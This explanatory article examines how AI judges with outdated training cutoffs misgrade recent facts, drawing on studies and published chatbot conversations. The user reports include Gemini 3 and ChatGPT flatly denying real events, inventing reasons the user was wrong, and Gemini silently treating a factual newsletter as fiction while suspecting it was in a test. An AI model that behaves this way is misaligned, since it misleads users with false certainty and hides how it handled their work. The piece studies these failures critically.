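# How an outdated training cutoff makes AI judges mark current facts as wrong

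## What an AI judge knows and where its knowledge stops

Developers often use one large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade another's answers, because paying people to grade thousands of them is slow and expensive. The model that does the grading is called an AI judge. Unless someone gives it more information, the judge relies on its training text, which stops at some date. If a fact changes after that date, the judge may mark a correct answer wrong because it contradicts the training text, and may accept an answer that is no longer true.

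The correct answer to "Who is the mayor of Paris?" changed on Sunday 29 March 2026. Anne Hidalgo had won the office in 2014 and again in 2020. She chose not to seek a third term, and her former first deputy, Emmanuel Grégoire, won the run-off to succeed her, according to AP's *Emmanuel Grégoire, a Socialist long involved in local politics* (2026). The formal handover came a week after the vote, when the Council of Paris elected Grégoire and Hidalgo left the city hall, according to Boursorama's *A Paris Emmanuel Grégoire prend le relais d'Anne Hidalgo* (2026). A judge whose training text ends before the handover may be asked to assess both names as answers.

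### How a model grades an answer

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, describe a judge as a function with four inputs and three outputs. In words rather than their symbols:

(result, explanation, feedback) = judge(type, criteria, item, references)

The item is the answer under review, and the criteria tell the judge what to look for, such as accuracy or fluency. The type is the form of the comparison. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so it reads "Emmanuel Grégoire" and returns right or wrong, or a number. A pairwise judge reads "Emmanuel Grégoire" and "Anne Hidalgo" and picks the better one. A listwise judge ranks a whole list. These forms don't always give consistent results. Li and colleagues point out that a judge can give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees them together.

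How much a judge needs to know depends heavily on whether it is given a reference answer, which is optional. If the reference answer is "Emmanuel Grégoire", the judge only has to check whether the answer being graded matches, which in principle takes no knowledge of French politics. Without a reference answer, documents or a search tool, the judge is closed-book, meaning it has to grade from memory. Li and colleagues warn that grading without references works poorly in areas where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge.

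A judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, or give the verdict first and then justify it. Language models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so reasoning can change the verdict only if it comes first. Reasoning first therefore seems better, but it cannot supply an election result that the training text never contained.

The four inputs don't include today's date. Someone could write it into the prompt, but the setup doesn't require it. The judge's knowledge of the world is part of the function rather than an input, and it stops at the model's training cutoff.

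### The training cutoff, and a model without a clock

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) defines the training cutoff as the date when the collection of a model's training data ended. Training turns that data into weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The knowledge held in the weights is called parametric knowledge. The weights normally don't change after release, so a model run a year later has the same parametric knowledge as on the day it was released.

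The model also can't read the clock of the computer it runs on. It receives only its input, so it can't look up today's date if the input doesn't include it. Chat products often add the date automatically, but a quickly written grading script may well leave it out.

A judge can be out of date on the day it is released. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists a release date of 9 June 2026 and a training cutoff of January 2026 on its *Claude Fable 5* page. The model thus came out ten weeks after the Paris handover, with training data that ended about two months before the handover. That data could well include Grégoire's campaign for mayor, which AP says began in 2025, but it could not include the election result.

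If a user tells Fable 5 that today is 7 October 2026, it has enough to work out that Paris has probably held its election and that Hidalgo has probably gone. It can't work out who won. Rachida Dati, the conservative candidate, was also in the race and took about 41% in the run-off. The honest verdict on the answer "Emmanuel Grégoire" would be "cannot tell", which researchers call abstention. Without the date, nothing prompts the model to go down that road in the first place, and Hidalgo is simply the mayor. (All of this follows from the dates. It is not a test of how Fable 5 behaves.)

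### The last months are thin

A model often lacks reliable knowledge of the period just before its stated cutoff because its training data contains relatively little about that period. Its effective cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge is reliable, can therefore be months earlier than the stated one.

Hung attributes the thin coverage of recent events to the fact that people keep citing, indexing and copying news long after it happens, so a recent event has left fewer traces on the web than an equally important older one. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, point to two other causes. Common Crawl, the large public archive of web pages that many developers train on, carries a lot of outdated content, and the filters that should remove duplicates miss some of them. Hung and Pęzik's group both credit the same earlier work by Cheng and colleagues. The explanations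 are compatible, and both apply to the Paris example. The web has twelve years of pages that call Hidalgo the mayor and only a few months of pages that call Grégoire the mayor.

*Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) estimates a model's effective cutoff from perplexity, roughly how improbable the model finds a given text. The researchers ran New York Times articles through several models month by month. Perplexity rose in early 2020, exactly when the models' last batch of Common Crawl pages ended. For newspaper text in this test, the effective cutoff therefore matched the stated one, so the two don't always differ. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which rules out most commercial models.

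LLMLagBench avoids that problem by asking models questions about the news. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and checked the questions by hand. They kept 1,713, about seven per week, that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke. One of them is who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Each tested model answers every question and may write "I don't know". An AI judge scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 points against a reference answer.

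The researchers then line up the scores by date and run an algorithm called PELT, which looks for dates at which the average shifts abruptly. It doesn't need to know in advance how many shifts there are, and it charges a penalty for each one so that random noise doesn't produce dozens. They also asked the models for their own cutoffs. A few of the results from Pęzik and colleagues:

| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Breaks in the scores | Cutoff according to the model |
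|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | July 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

GPT-4o's pattern is simpler than that of Claude Sonnet 4, whose average drops at two breaks, from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05. The researchers suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 was first trained on data up to early 2023 and later received a lighter update. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reliable knowledge ends ten months before the cutoff date that OpenAI gives.

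The last column gives little reason to expect a judge to adjust for its own outdated knowledge. GPT-OSS-120B's estimate of its own cutoff is off by about two years, even measured against the break in its scores. Even with today's date in its prompt, a judge needs to know its cutoff to tell how much it has missed.

These models are old by now, but the live leaderboard, where Pęzik and colleagues publish scores for each month, covers some newer ones and shows their scores falling before the cutoff. GPT-5, with a stated cutoff of 30 September 2024, averages 1.86 points on questions from May 2024, 1.46 for June, 0.91 for July, 0.89 for August and 0.51 for September. Claude Opus 4.5's scores fall much longer before the cutoff listed on the leaderboard, August 2025. It scores 1.50 for December 2024, 0.62 for February 2025 and zero for June. Each month has only about thirty questions, so individual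 scores are noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain a decline like that.

A more serious caveat is that the benchmark scores a refusal as zero even if the fact is in the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95.1% of the questions after its second break. The benchmark therefore measures what a model will answer, which can be less than what it has stored. It's also unclear how this carries over to judging, because a model that declines to name the mayor of Paris may still give a verdict when prompted to answer "right" or "wrong". Some models decline much less often. GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32.2% of the questions after its break and got most of the rest wrong.

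### Four combinations of judge and answer

If a closed-book judge trusts its memory and is asked about the mayor of Paris after 29 March 2026, there are four possibilities.

| | Up-to-date answer: "Emmanuel Grégoire" | Outdated answer: "Anne Hidalgo" |
|---|---|---|
| **Up-to-date judge** | accepts it, correctly | rejects it, correctly |
| **Outdated judge** | rejects it: false rejection | accepts it: false acceptance |

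Both errors are in the bottom row. A pointwise judge makes them on separate answers, while a pairwise judge combines them in one wrong choice, picking Hidalgo over Grégoire. An outdated answer key can cause the same two errors even when the judge is up to date.

An outdated judge can rank a worse system above a better one. In an invented test of 100 questions, ten are about facts that changed after the judge's cutoff. System A gets all 100 right. System B gets 90 right and gives the outdated answer to the other ten, so the true score is 100 to 90. A judge that errs on all ten takes ten points from A and gives ten to B, which makes the score 90 to 100. Real judges won't err every time, but the order flips if they err on more than five of the ten.

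A false rejection can also look correct. An outdated judge might explain that Grégoire was Hidalgo's first deputy, which was true from 2018 to 2024, and conclude that the answer confuses the deputy with the mayor. A developer who skims that explanation would think the judge had caught a mistake. False acceptance is even harder to notice, because the judge agrees with the answer and nobody has a reason to check it.

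LLMLagBench itself may have this problem. Its AI judge is DeepSeek-V3-0324, whose own scores on the benchmark drop in July 2024. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a question about when the boxer George Foreman died, which was on 21 March 2025. If a model answers that Foreman is still alive, the judge might treat the answer as plausible and give it a high score, even though the reference answer gives the correct date.

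They offer this as a possibility, but it seems uncommon in their data. One model they examined got full marks on 20 of 252 answers (7.9%) about events after its cutoff, including lucky guesses. The judge's scores also agreed well with those of two human graders on a sample of 500 questions, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is reassuring about judges with a good answer key, but it is little evidence of how reliable closed-book judges are.

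### Why the graded system may know more than its judge

Teams often can't use the best-informed model available as the judge, because tests are meant for trying out new models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff of June 2026. A team that set up its tests in the summer with Fable 5 as the judge, and then used them on Fable 5.1, would have a judge from before the Paris handover grading a model from after it. The team would also have a decent reason to keep that judge, because changing it makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Anthropic doesn't plan to retire Fable 5 before June 2027, so the mismatch could last a while.

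Even Fable 5.1 could get this question wrong. If its knowledge thins out before its cutoff, as GPT-5's does, nearly all the text that calls Grégoire the mayor dates from the months it covers thinly. But the mayor of a capital city gets far more coverage than the average news item, so Fable 5.1 may well get it right.

A system can also search, which lets it find the March news reports whatever its cutoff. If the graded system and the judge are the same model but only the graded system can search, the judge will mark down its correct answer. Search doesn't guarantee a current answer, though. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model may not notice that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results.

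### An early statement of the problem

The December 2024 survey by Li and colleagues describes this weakness under the heading "Knowledge Recency". In their example, a judge compares two answers to a question about COVID-19, one based on current World Health Organization guidelines and the other on guidelines from 2020. A judge that has never seen the update might prefer the outdated answer because it deems it more accurate. This is the pairwise version of the Paris case, with higher stakes. They suggest letting the judge query up-to-date sources while it grades, or updating its training from time to time. They caution that full retraining is costly and can overwrite things the model knew before.

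The example is hypothetical: Li and colleagues ran no judge on the two answers, and they don't report how often the error occurs. The closest thing to a real instance in LLMLagBench involves a model giving advice. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers calls for action. It answered from older, less strict American standards without mentioning that they might be outdated. The EU had made that level its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's knowledge ends. A judge with the same gap would have no basis for marking that advice down, but one anecdote about one model can't show how often judges make the mistake.

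## Gemini 3 and ChatGPT deny current events

From late 2025 onwards, several users published conversations in which a chatbot rejected a true statement about an event after its training cutoff. Hardly any of them had asked for a grade, but the chatbot was in much the same position as a closed-book judge, because it had to assess a claim that its parametric knowledge couldn't confirm. The transcripts also include the chatbot's reasons, which a score alone would omit.

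### Karpathy tells Gemini 3 the date

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model's training data ran through 2024, and it had no internet access at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it.

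Karpathy says he then gave Gemini 3 articles, images and Google Image results, and it called them all fake. It said real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and cited tiny details in the thumbnails as proof. Karpathy eventually noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. After he turned it on, the model ran searches, accepted the date and apologised.

The evidence Karpathy pasted in didn't change Gemini 3's answer, but similar evidence did when the model fetched it itself. That is a bad sign for judging, because an answer under review also reaches the judge as text that somebody else put in the prompt. But this is only one conversation, and Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's messages).

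The previous model had a similar problem. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes a note in the model's reasoning that treated dates from 2025 as far in the future and the clock on the user's machine as probably wrong. When the user asked what day it thought it was, the model apologised for its error, then replied that 3 April 2025 was about a year away.

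### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The version WIRED used had a training cutoff of September 2024, more than a year before the raid.

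Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture. It told WIRED that no credible reporting supported the claim and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". By its own description, its information predated the raid, so it should not have ruled out the capture. Instead it suggested that the user had come across misinformation or a hypothetical scenario. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it.

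In a response quoted in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (Marcus, 2026), ChatGPT also attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines, social media misinformation and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, notes that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question properly.

WIRED's test is hard to generalise from, because ChatGPT's answers differed between users. Marcus tried it a couple of hours later, no longer saw the error, and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. CJR reports that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center repeated WIRED's question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

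Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published that same day, describes the opposite result. Its reporter put a series of questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, and all but ChatGPT confirmed the capture. ChatGPT drew on news reports but presented them as speculation. When the reporter asked whether the operation was legal, ChatGPT called the event fictitious and said that Donald Trump was not the sitting US president.

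The training cutoff alone doesn't explain that last mistake. Republic World says that the data for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time, ran to 31 August 2025, seven months after Trump took office. An older model may have answered the question, or GPT-5.2 may have relied on text from the years when Trump was out of office, but outsiders can't tell which.

ChatGPT was still denying the capture to at least one user in April. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long exchange in which ChatGPT argued that the arrest of a sitting head of state would dominate every front page and trigger emergency UN sessions, and claimed that none of this had happened. When the blogger passed on criticism from Claude, ChatGPT conceded that it should have said that it wasn't aware of the event and that a recent claim would need checking.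 It denied the capture again in the same message.

The blogger then listed sources that had reported the capture, including CNN, NPR, Al Jazeera and the Library of Congress. ChatGPT answered that a search tool might have made up the articles, or that the pages might be spoofed. Some doubt was fair, since a bare list of names is weak evidence, but ChatGPT still insisted that the capture had not happened.

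### Machado's Nobel Prize

In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes a milder dispute from 6 January. He was reading a New York Times article about the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado, which mentioned her Nobel Peace Prize, and asked ChatGPT 5.2 why she had won it. ChatGPT replied that she hadn't. It said she had received the Sakharov Prize, a human-rights award from the European Parliament, and that people often loosely call that a peace prize.

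Earp pasted in the passage from the New York Times. ChatGPT replied that the newspaper was wrong, had perhaps confused the two prizes, and should correct the error. He then searched Google and sent a screenshot of the results.

Machado did share the Sakharov Prize in 2024. The Nobel committee announced her prize in October 2025, after the cutoff that Republic World gives for GPT-5.2. ChatGPT's false correction drew on a true fact about a similar award. It was also right about who awards each prize and why the difference matters, which makes it fairly persuasive. Earp had seen the headlines about the Nobel, but he writes that he still wondered whether his memory was faulty.

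### Chatbots as editors

Editing is closer to grading, because an editor, like a judge, looks for problems in a finished text. Gurko (2026), in *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out*, describes using ChatGPT to edit an opinion piece that mentioned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York since 1 January 2026. ChatGPT objected that the mayor was Eric Adams. It conceded only after a long argument, even though Gurko had given it the date of Mamdani's swearing-in.

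Gurko wrote a new piece about the argument, had Claude edit it, and showed it to ChatGPT. ChatGPT falsely rejected the piece. It marked the statement that Mamdani was mayor as "factually incorrect" and said that Gurko could not publish the piece because this supposed error destroyed its whole argument. A reader who tried the same thing got the same claim about Adams, but ChatGPT corrected itself after the reader told it to search for the latest information.

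The problem was harder to see with Gemini 3. In November 2025, the writer of a newsletter about recent events in AI asked it to edit her drafts and read its reasoning, which Google shows to users in lightly summarised form. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but Gemini 3's reasoning treated that date as the future and the newsletter as a fictional scenario, to be edited for flow and internal consistency. It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as unverifiable. Gemini 3 then returned the edits she had asked for without indicating that it had treated her non-fiction as fiction.

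She reports that Gemini 3 often estimated a greater than 99% probability that it was in a simulated environment. It sometimes searched the web to check, but the results often made it more confident that it was.

In February 2026 another user went looking for the behaviour and found it with the first question that came to mind, who leads the US Department of War. Gemini 3 correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the news snippets from 2026 as suggesting an alternate reality or satire. Three more questions, including one about which language models were at the frontier, produced similar reasoning. The last question was about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, and the reasoning included the possibility that the user wanted predictions presented as news.

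This user says that Gemini 3 nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. That may not carry over to judging accuracy, because a judge has to decide whether a paragraph is true, which a model can avoid when it is only fixing the paragraph's flow. If the judge treats the text as fiction, it might fail every recent claim as made up. It might also grade only for consistency within the story, and then a wrong name could pass as easily as the right one.

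Users have offered two explanations. The newsletter writer suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on tests that it now responds to ordinary prompts as if they were tests. As support, she points out that it can reproduce a marker string from the BIG-bench benchmark's files, which was put there so that developers could exclude those files from training data. Another commenter thinks the date alone explains the behavior, because nearly all of the training text was written before late 2025, when anything set in that period was a forecast or fiction.

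The date explanation fits the examples better, since nearly all of them involve a date or event from after the training data ends. It doesn't rule out the other explanation, and both could affect a judge, because a grading prompt contains recent claims and really is part of a test.

These episodes can't establish an error rate, because people post the conversations that go wrong and nobody has counted the times ChatGPT got Maduro or Mamdani right. Estimating a rate requires a planned sample, such as the 12,600 responses that Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* collected from six chatbots. The conversations, the last of which took place in May 2026, are also weak evidence about later models, especially as companies can change a chatbot without changing its name.

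### How a denial becomes a false rejection

The transcripts show how the chatbots got to the wrong answer. Three moves keep coming up, often within a single reply.

One is to go from "I have no record of it" to "it did not happen". How strongly a missing record counts against an event depends on a ratio, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(no record | it happened) ÷ P(no record | it did not happen)

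If a president were captured, someone who follows the news would have almost no chance of hearing nothing about it. The ratio is therefore close to zero, and having heard nothing is excellent evidence that it didn't happen. For a model whose training text ends before the event, the probability of having no record of it is practically 1 whether or not it happened, so the ratio is 1 and the missing record is no evidence either way.

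ChatGPT's argument about front pages and UN sessions would have been a good one from someone with access to current news. It becomes more convincing for bigger events, because they should leave more traces. A closed-book judge that reasons this way about the answer "Emmanuel Grégoire" would find no record of him becoming mayor of Paris and mark the answer wrong, when it should answer "cannot tell".

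The chatbots also invent a reason why the user is mistaken. They attribute the claim that Machado won the Nobel to confusion with the Sakharov Prize, and dates from 2025 to a faulty clock. In a grading task, the invented reason would appear in the judge's explanation and make the false rejection look correct. If the developer used that feedback to improve the graded system, it could push a system that had correctly credited Machado with the Nobel to stop doing so.

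Finally, the chatbots discount evidence that conflicts with what they learned in training. They dismissed Karpathy's articles as forgeries and treated the New York Times passage as an error to correct. A judge that does the same might penalize an answer more for citing evidence. It could treat "Emmanuel Grégoire" as a simple mistake, but "Emmanuel Grégoire, elected in March 2026, according to AP" as a mistake backed by a fabricated source, which many grading instructions treat as worse. Giving the judge a reference answer or a news report could also be less effective, since these too reach it as text in its prompt.

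Some suspicion of that text is still useful. People feed false claims to language models, and one user wondered whether Gemini's doubts were a side effect of training it to resist manipulation. ChatGPT similarly defended itself to the blog In That Howling Infinite by warning against accepting dramatic claims without checking them. On 22 May, when the blogger asked whether it had changed its mind about Mamdani, it said yes, but later said it had no new evidence for the change. A judge that changes its answer that easily would also be useless, because it would accept Rachida Dati, who lost the Paris run-off, as mayor just as readily as Grégoire.

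## Rating claims about events the judge has never heard of

A planned test gives a fairer picture of how a model treats recent claims than the published conversations about Maduro and Mamdani do. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They were looking for a defence against misinformation, not studying AI judges, but the task is close to what a closed-book pointwise judge does. A model scored one claim at a time, without sources.

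### The experiment

The main model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023. Guo and colleagues chose eight events that happened after that date. They gathered 40 true claims about the events from news outlets and official sources, and had a larger model, GPT-4o, write 240 false ones of similar length.

GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was on a scale from 1 to 7. The prompt told it to answer as a particular American adult, with a profile based on a real person's answers to more than 500 survey questions. Each of the 50 personas rated all 280 claims in separate calls, for a total of 14,000 ratings for each version of the prompt.

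Without any further help, the model gave the true claims an average rating of 4.03 and the false ones 3.25. The middle of the scale is 4, so the average for true claims was close to neutral, much milder than ChatGPT's "That didn't happen" about Maduro. But an average of 4 could come from rating every true claim 4, or from rating half of them 1 and the other half 7, which would mean many false rejections.

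Average ratings also depend on how often a model gives ratings near the ends of the scale, so Guo and colleagues also report the AUC (area under the curve), which depends only on the order of the ratings. The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68, so it got roughly one pair in three wrong.

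In July 2026, Guo and colleagues asked 749 American adults to rate some of the same claims. The adults rated the true claims at about 5.1 on average, a point higher than GPT-4o-mini did. Unlike the model, they could have followed the events in the news.

The model did have some general knowledge to draw on. In a separate call, the researchers asked it what it based its judgement of each claim on. For 122 of the false claims, it reported relevant knowledge of the topic, and the true claims scored 1.27 points higher than these. For another 108 false claims, it reported no reliable factual basis, and the gap was only 0.28 points. It rated these false claims at about 3.75, almost as high as the true ones.

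This split relies on the model's own account of what it knows, which may not be accurate; GPT-OSS-120B was wrong about its own cutoff by about two years. Still, the pattern makes sense. A model that knows city councils elect French mayors can doubt a claim that the president appointed one, even if it has never heard of the person, but that knowledge doesn't help it choose between Emmanuel Grégoire and Rachida Dati.

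### Asking for accuracy, and teaching persuasion tactics

The researchers then tried four additions to the prompt. One was a short question about whether the claim was accurate, and another was a short reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. A third listed persuasion tactics common in misinformation, and the fourth, which Guo and colleagues call the full briefing, combined that list with the reminder.

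| Addition to the prompt | Average for true claims minus average for false claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 |
| Question about accuracy | 0.77 |
| Reminder alone | 1.00 |
| List of tactics alone | 1.61 |
| List and reminder (full briefing) | 2.06 |

Asking the model "to the best of your knowledge, is this claim accurate?" did not change the gap, and the AUC fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.67. This is discouraging for closed-book judging because a typical grading prompt asks much the same thing. The question makes the model rely on its parametric knowledge, which doesn't cover the event.

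The list of tactics worked much better, raising the AUC to about 0.82 without the reminder and 0.81 with the reminder. The full briefing also raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered the average for false claims from 3.25 to 2.63.

Guo and colleagues drew the list from 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had reviewed between January 2019 and April 2024. GPT-4o labelled the tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted the labels into 48 strategies and then 13 groups. Nothing in the list concerns the eight events. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appear in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Some tactics appear together more often than chance would predict, such as conspiracy theories with fear and fabricated information.

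A list like this probably helps a model that doesn't know what happened because it shows which kinds of presentation are typical of misinformation. Guo and colleagues suggest that an evaluator without the facts relies more on how a claim is presented. Consistent with this, the full briefing widened the gap more for claims on which the model had reported no factual basis (1.38 points) than for those where it knew something about the topic (1.19 points).

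Some of the gain may come from having the model write something before it gives a rating, which can change the rating whatever the list contains. Both prompts with the list told the model to name the tactics it found first, while the other prompts asked for the rating immediately, so the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the list.

### Why half the briefing made Gemini doubt the truth

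Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the claims on which that model reported no factual basis. The gap between its average ratings for true and false claims was 0.88 points without help and 1.96 with the full briefing. With the list but not the reminder, the gap fell to 0.44, because the average for true claims dropped from 5.26 to 4.82 while the average for false claims didn't drop.

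A tactic is evidence against a claim only if it is more common in false claims than in true ones. We can't tell that from the list, because it describes a collection in which fact-checkers had rated 76.3% of the claims false and only 4.3% true. A true news item may well quote a minister or describe something frightening. A model that has just read that most misinformation appeals to authority might take the minister's quote as a sign that the item is false.

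The reminder prevents that step by stating that a persuasion tactic describes how somebody communicates a claim and has no bearing on whether the claim is true. It also instructs the model to assess plausibility separately and to be sceptical only of claims that are both implausible and full of tactics. GPT-4o-mini did fine without the reminder, so the problem doesn't affect every model. But a developer who gives a judge a list of typical signs of made-up answers should probably also check how the list affects its ratings of correct answers.

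Style can also make a false claim more believable. In another test, GPT-4o wrote 2,000 false claims about 20 events, some using the tactics. GPT-4o-mini's average belief rose from 2.68 for the plain versions to 2.94 for the most persuasive group. The full briefing lowered belief by more than this increase. Because the test contained no true claims, it can't show whether the model also became more suspicious of true ones.

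### From believability to grading

The briefing would help little with the question about the mayor of Paris. "Anne Hidalgo is the mayor of Paris" was true until March 2026, and it contains no fear, conspiracy or fabrication to distinguish it from "Emmanuel Grégoire is the mayor of Paris." The false claims in the experiment were inventions written by a language model, and a judge can spot some of those by their style, but an outdated fact has no such style. Guo and colleagues limit their result to AI-generated misinformation and say that it may not extend to falsehoods written by people.

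The study has other limits that make its numbers hard to apply directly to AI judges. Both models are small and now old. Playing a persona may pull a model's rating towards what that person would believe, whereas a judge isn't asked to rate as someone else would. The narrow confidence interval around the unaided gap of 0.77 (0.71 to 0.84) reflects only differences among the 50 personas. All the claims come from eight events, and another eight could give a different result.

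The ratings also don't sort claims into right and wrong, so to turn 4.03 into a rate of false rejection, someone would have to decide which ratings count as "wrong" and then count the true claims rated that low. Guo and colleagues had no reason to do that. Their experiment supports only the conclusion that a small model, unaided, could barely tell true claims from invented ones when it had no relevant knowledge, and that asking it to consider accuracy didn't help.

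### How often ordinary judges make the mistake

A general rate for this error is hard to find. Measuring it would require a set of questions whose answers changed after the judge's cutoff, with the judge grading both the current and the outdated answer to each. It would also require a comparison set of questions whose answers hadn't changed, because judges make many mistakes unrelated to dates.

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) provides some of the evidence. Five models answered questions from five collections, and five judges then graded the 7,500 answers as true or false: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each judge saw the question, the answer and a reference answer, so none was closed-book. The study mainly proposes letting two judges vote and calling in a third only when they disagree. A later version came out as *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad,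 2025).

Badshah and Sajjad read 100 errors from each judge, 50 false acceptances and 50 false rejections, to see what kinds of mistakes the judges made. Because they chose equal numbers of each, the sample can't show how common either error is, or even which is more common. They report that the judges misread some references to recent events and new terminology, but they don't say how many of the errors were of this kind.

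Badshah and Sajjad compared the judges with human graders on FreshQA and HotpotQA. FreshQA is a set of 600 questions, including some about fast-changing facts, whose answers its maintainers keep up to date. HotpotQA asks about older information from Wikipedia. They used macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers and has a maximum of 1. Individual judges scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on HotpotQA but only between 0.61 and 0.84 on FreshQA.

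The cutoff is probably only one of several causes of that difference. FreshQA also contains questions with false premises, which are tricky to grade at any time. The judges did badly on some TriviaQA answers too, with scores as low as 0.64, even though those trivia questions date from 2017. The voting results also suggest that the cutoff isn't the only cause. Using GPT-3.5-turbo to settle disagreements between Llama and Mistral raised the FreshQA scores to between 0.83 and 0.94. GPT-3.5-turbo is older than Llama 3.1, so it is unlikely to have contributed any recent news. More likely, it sometimes read the reference answer correctly when one of the others hadn't.

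The one dated example in the study is a false acceptance. The question was when the New England Patriots had last played the Miami Dolphins, and the reference answer was 24 November 2024. A model answered 1 January 2023. The judge accepted this answer, with the explanation that the date matched the information provided. Badshah and Sajjad don't name the judge, but the game took place more than a year after October 2023, which Pęzik and colleagues give as the likely knowledge cutoff for Llama 3.1.

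AI judges also reject correct answers when the facts have not changed. Mistral 7B rejected the correct answer that Hermann Müller was the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles. It stated that Müller had been chancellor and named Gustav Stresemann instead, although the reference answer was Müller. The treaty dates from 1919, so a training cutoff cannot explain the error.

For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two of its authors checked an AI judge's verdicts on answers by GPT-4o. The judge had rejected answers they considered correct in 10.8% of all cases and accepted incorrect ones in 0.9%. This means it rejected 15% of the correct answers. But the paper's example of these rejections is an accurate answer that only lacked detail, so the 15% would be a measure of the judge's strictness rather than of its outdated knowledge.

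Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* describes a July 2026 test of how 15 AI assistants answered questions, not how they graded answers. Each assistant got 100 questions, half in German and half in English. Together they missed 242 real changes, about 16% of the 1,500 answers, and made up no changes. The assistants that visibly searched for every question stayed current, while those that relied on stored knowledge did not.

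A website's own test is fairly weak evidence, and answering a question differs from judging an answer. A model that writes "Anne Hidalgo" when asked for the mayor may still rate Grégoire's name as the better answer when shown it. But if models often miss changes and rarely invent them, an outdated judge's mistakes won't cancel out and will tend to favour whichever system gives the older answer.

### Lenient judges

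Other research suggests that judges without a reference answer make the opposite mistake and accept too much. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts. The judges' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look good when a judge sees them one at a time. The ratings also changed from one run to the next. Such a judge might give the answers "Grégoire" and "Hidalgo" the same high mark.

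The responses came from a preference dataset, which pairs a chosen response with a rejected one for each prompt. The result may not hold for short factual answers. But Badshah and Sajjad found something similar on time-sensitive questions. Their judges tended to mark answers as true even when the answers were wrong and the prompt included a reference answer.

Chatbots flatly deny some news, yet AI judges can also be too lenient, possibly because the result depends on whether the model's training data contained a different answer. ChatGPT rejected claims that contradicted its training data, in which Maduro was president of Venezuela and Eric Adams was mayor of New York. When the training data contains nothing about an event, it also contains nothing that contradicts the claim, so the model may accept a plausible answer. GPT-4o-mini rated both true and invented claims near the middle of the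 scale, which fits this explanation reasonably well, but none of these studies tested it directly.

If this is right, time-sensitive facts are the worst case. Leniency makes the judge more likely to accept either answer, but its training data supports only the outdated one.

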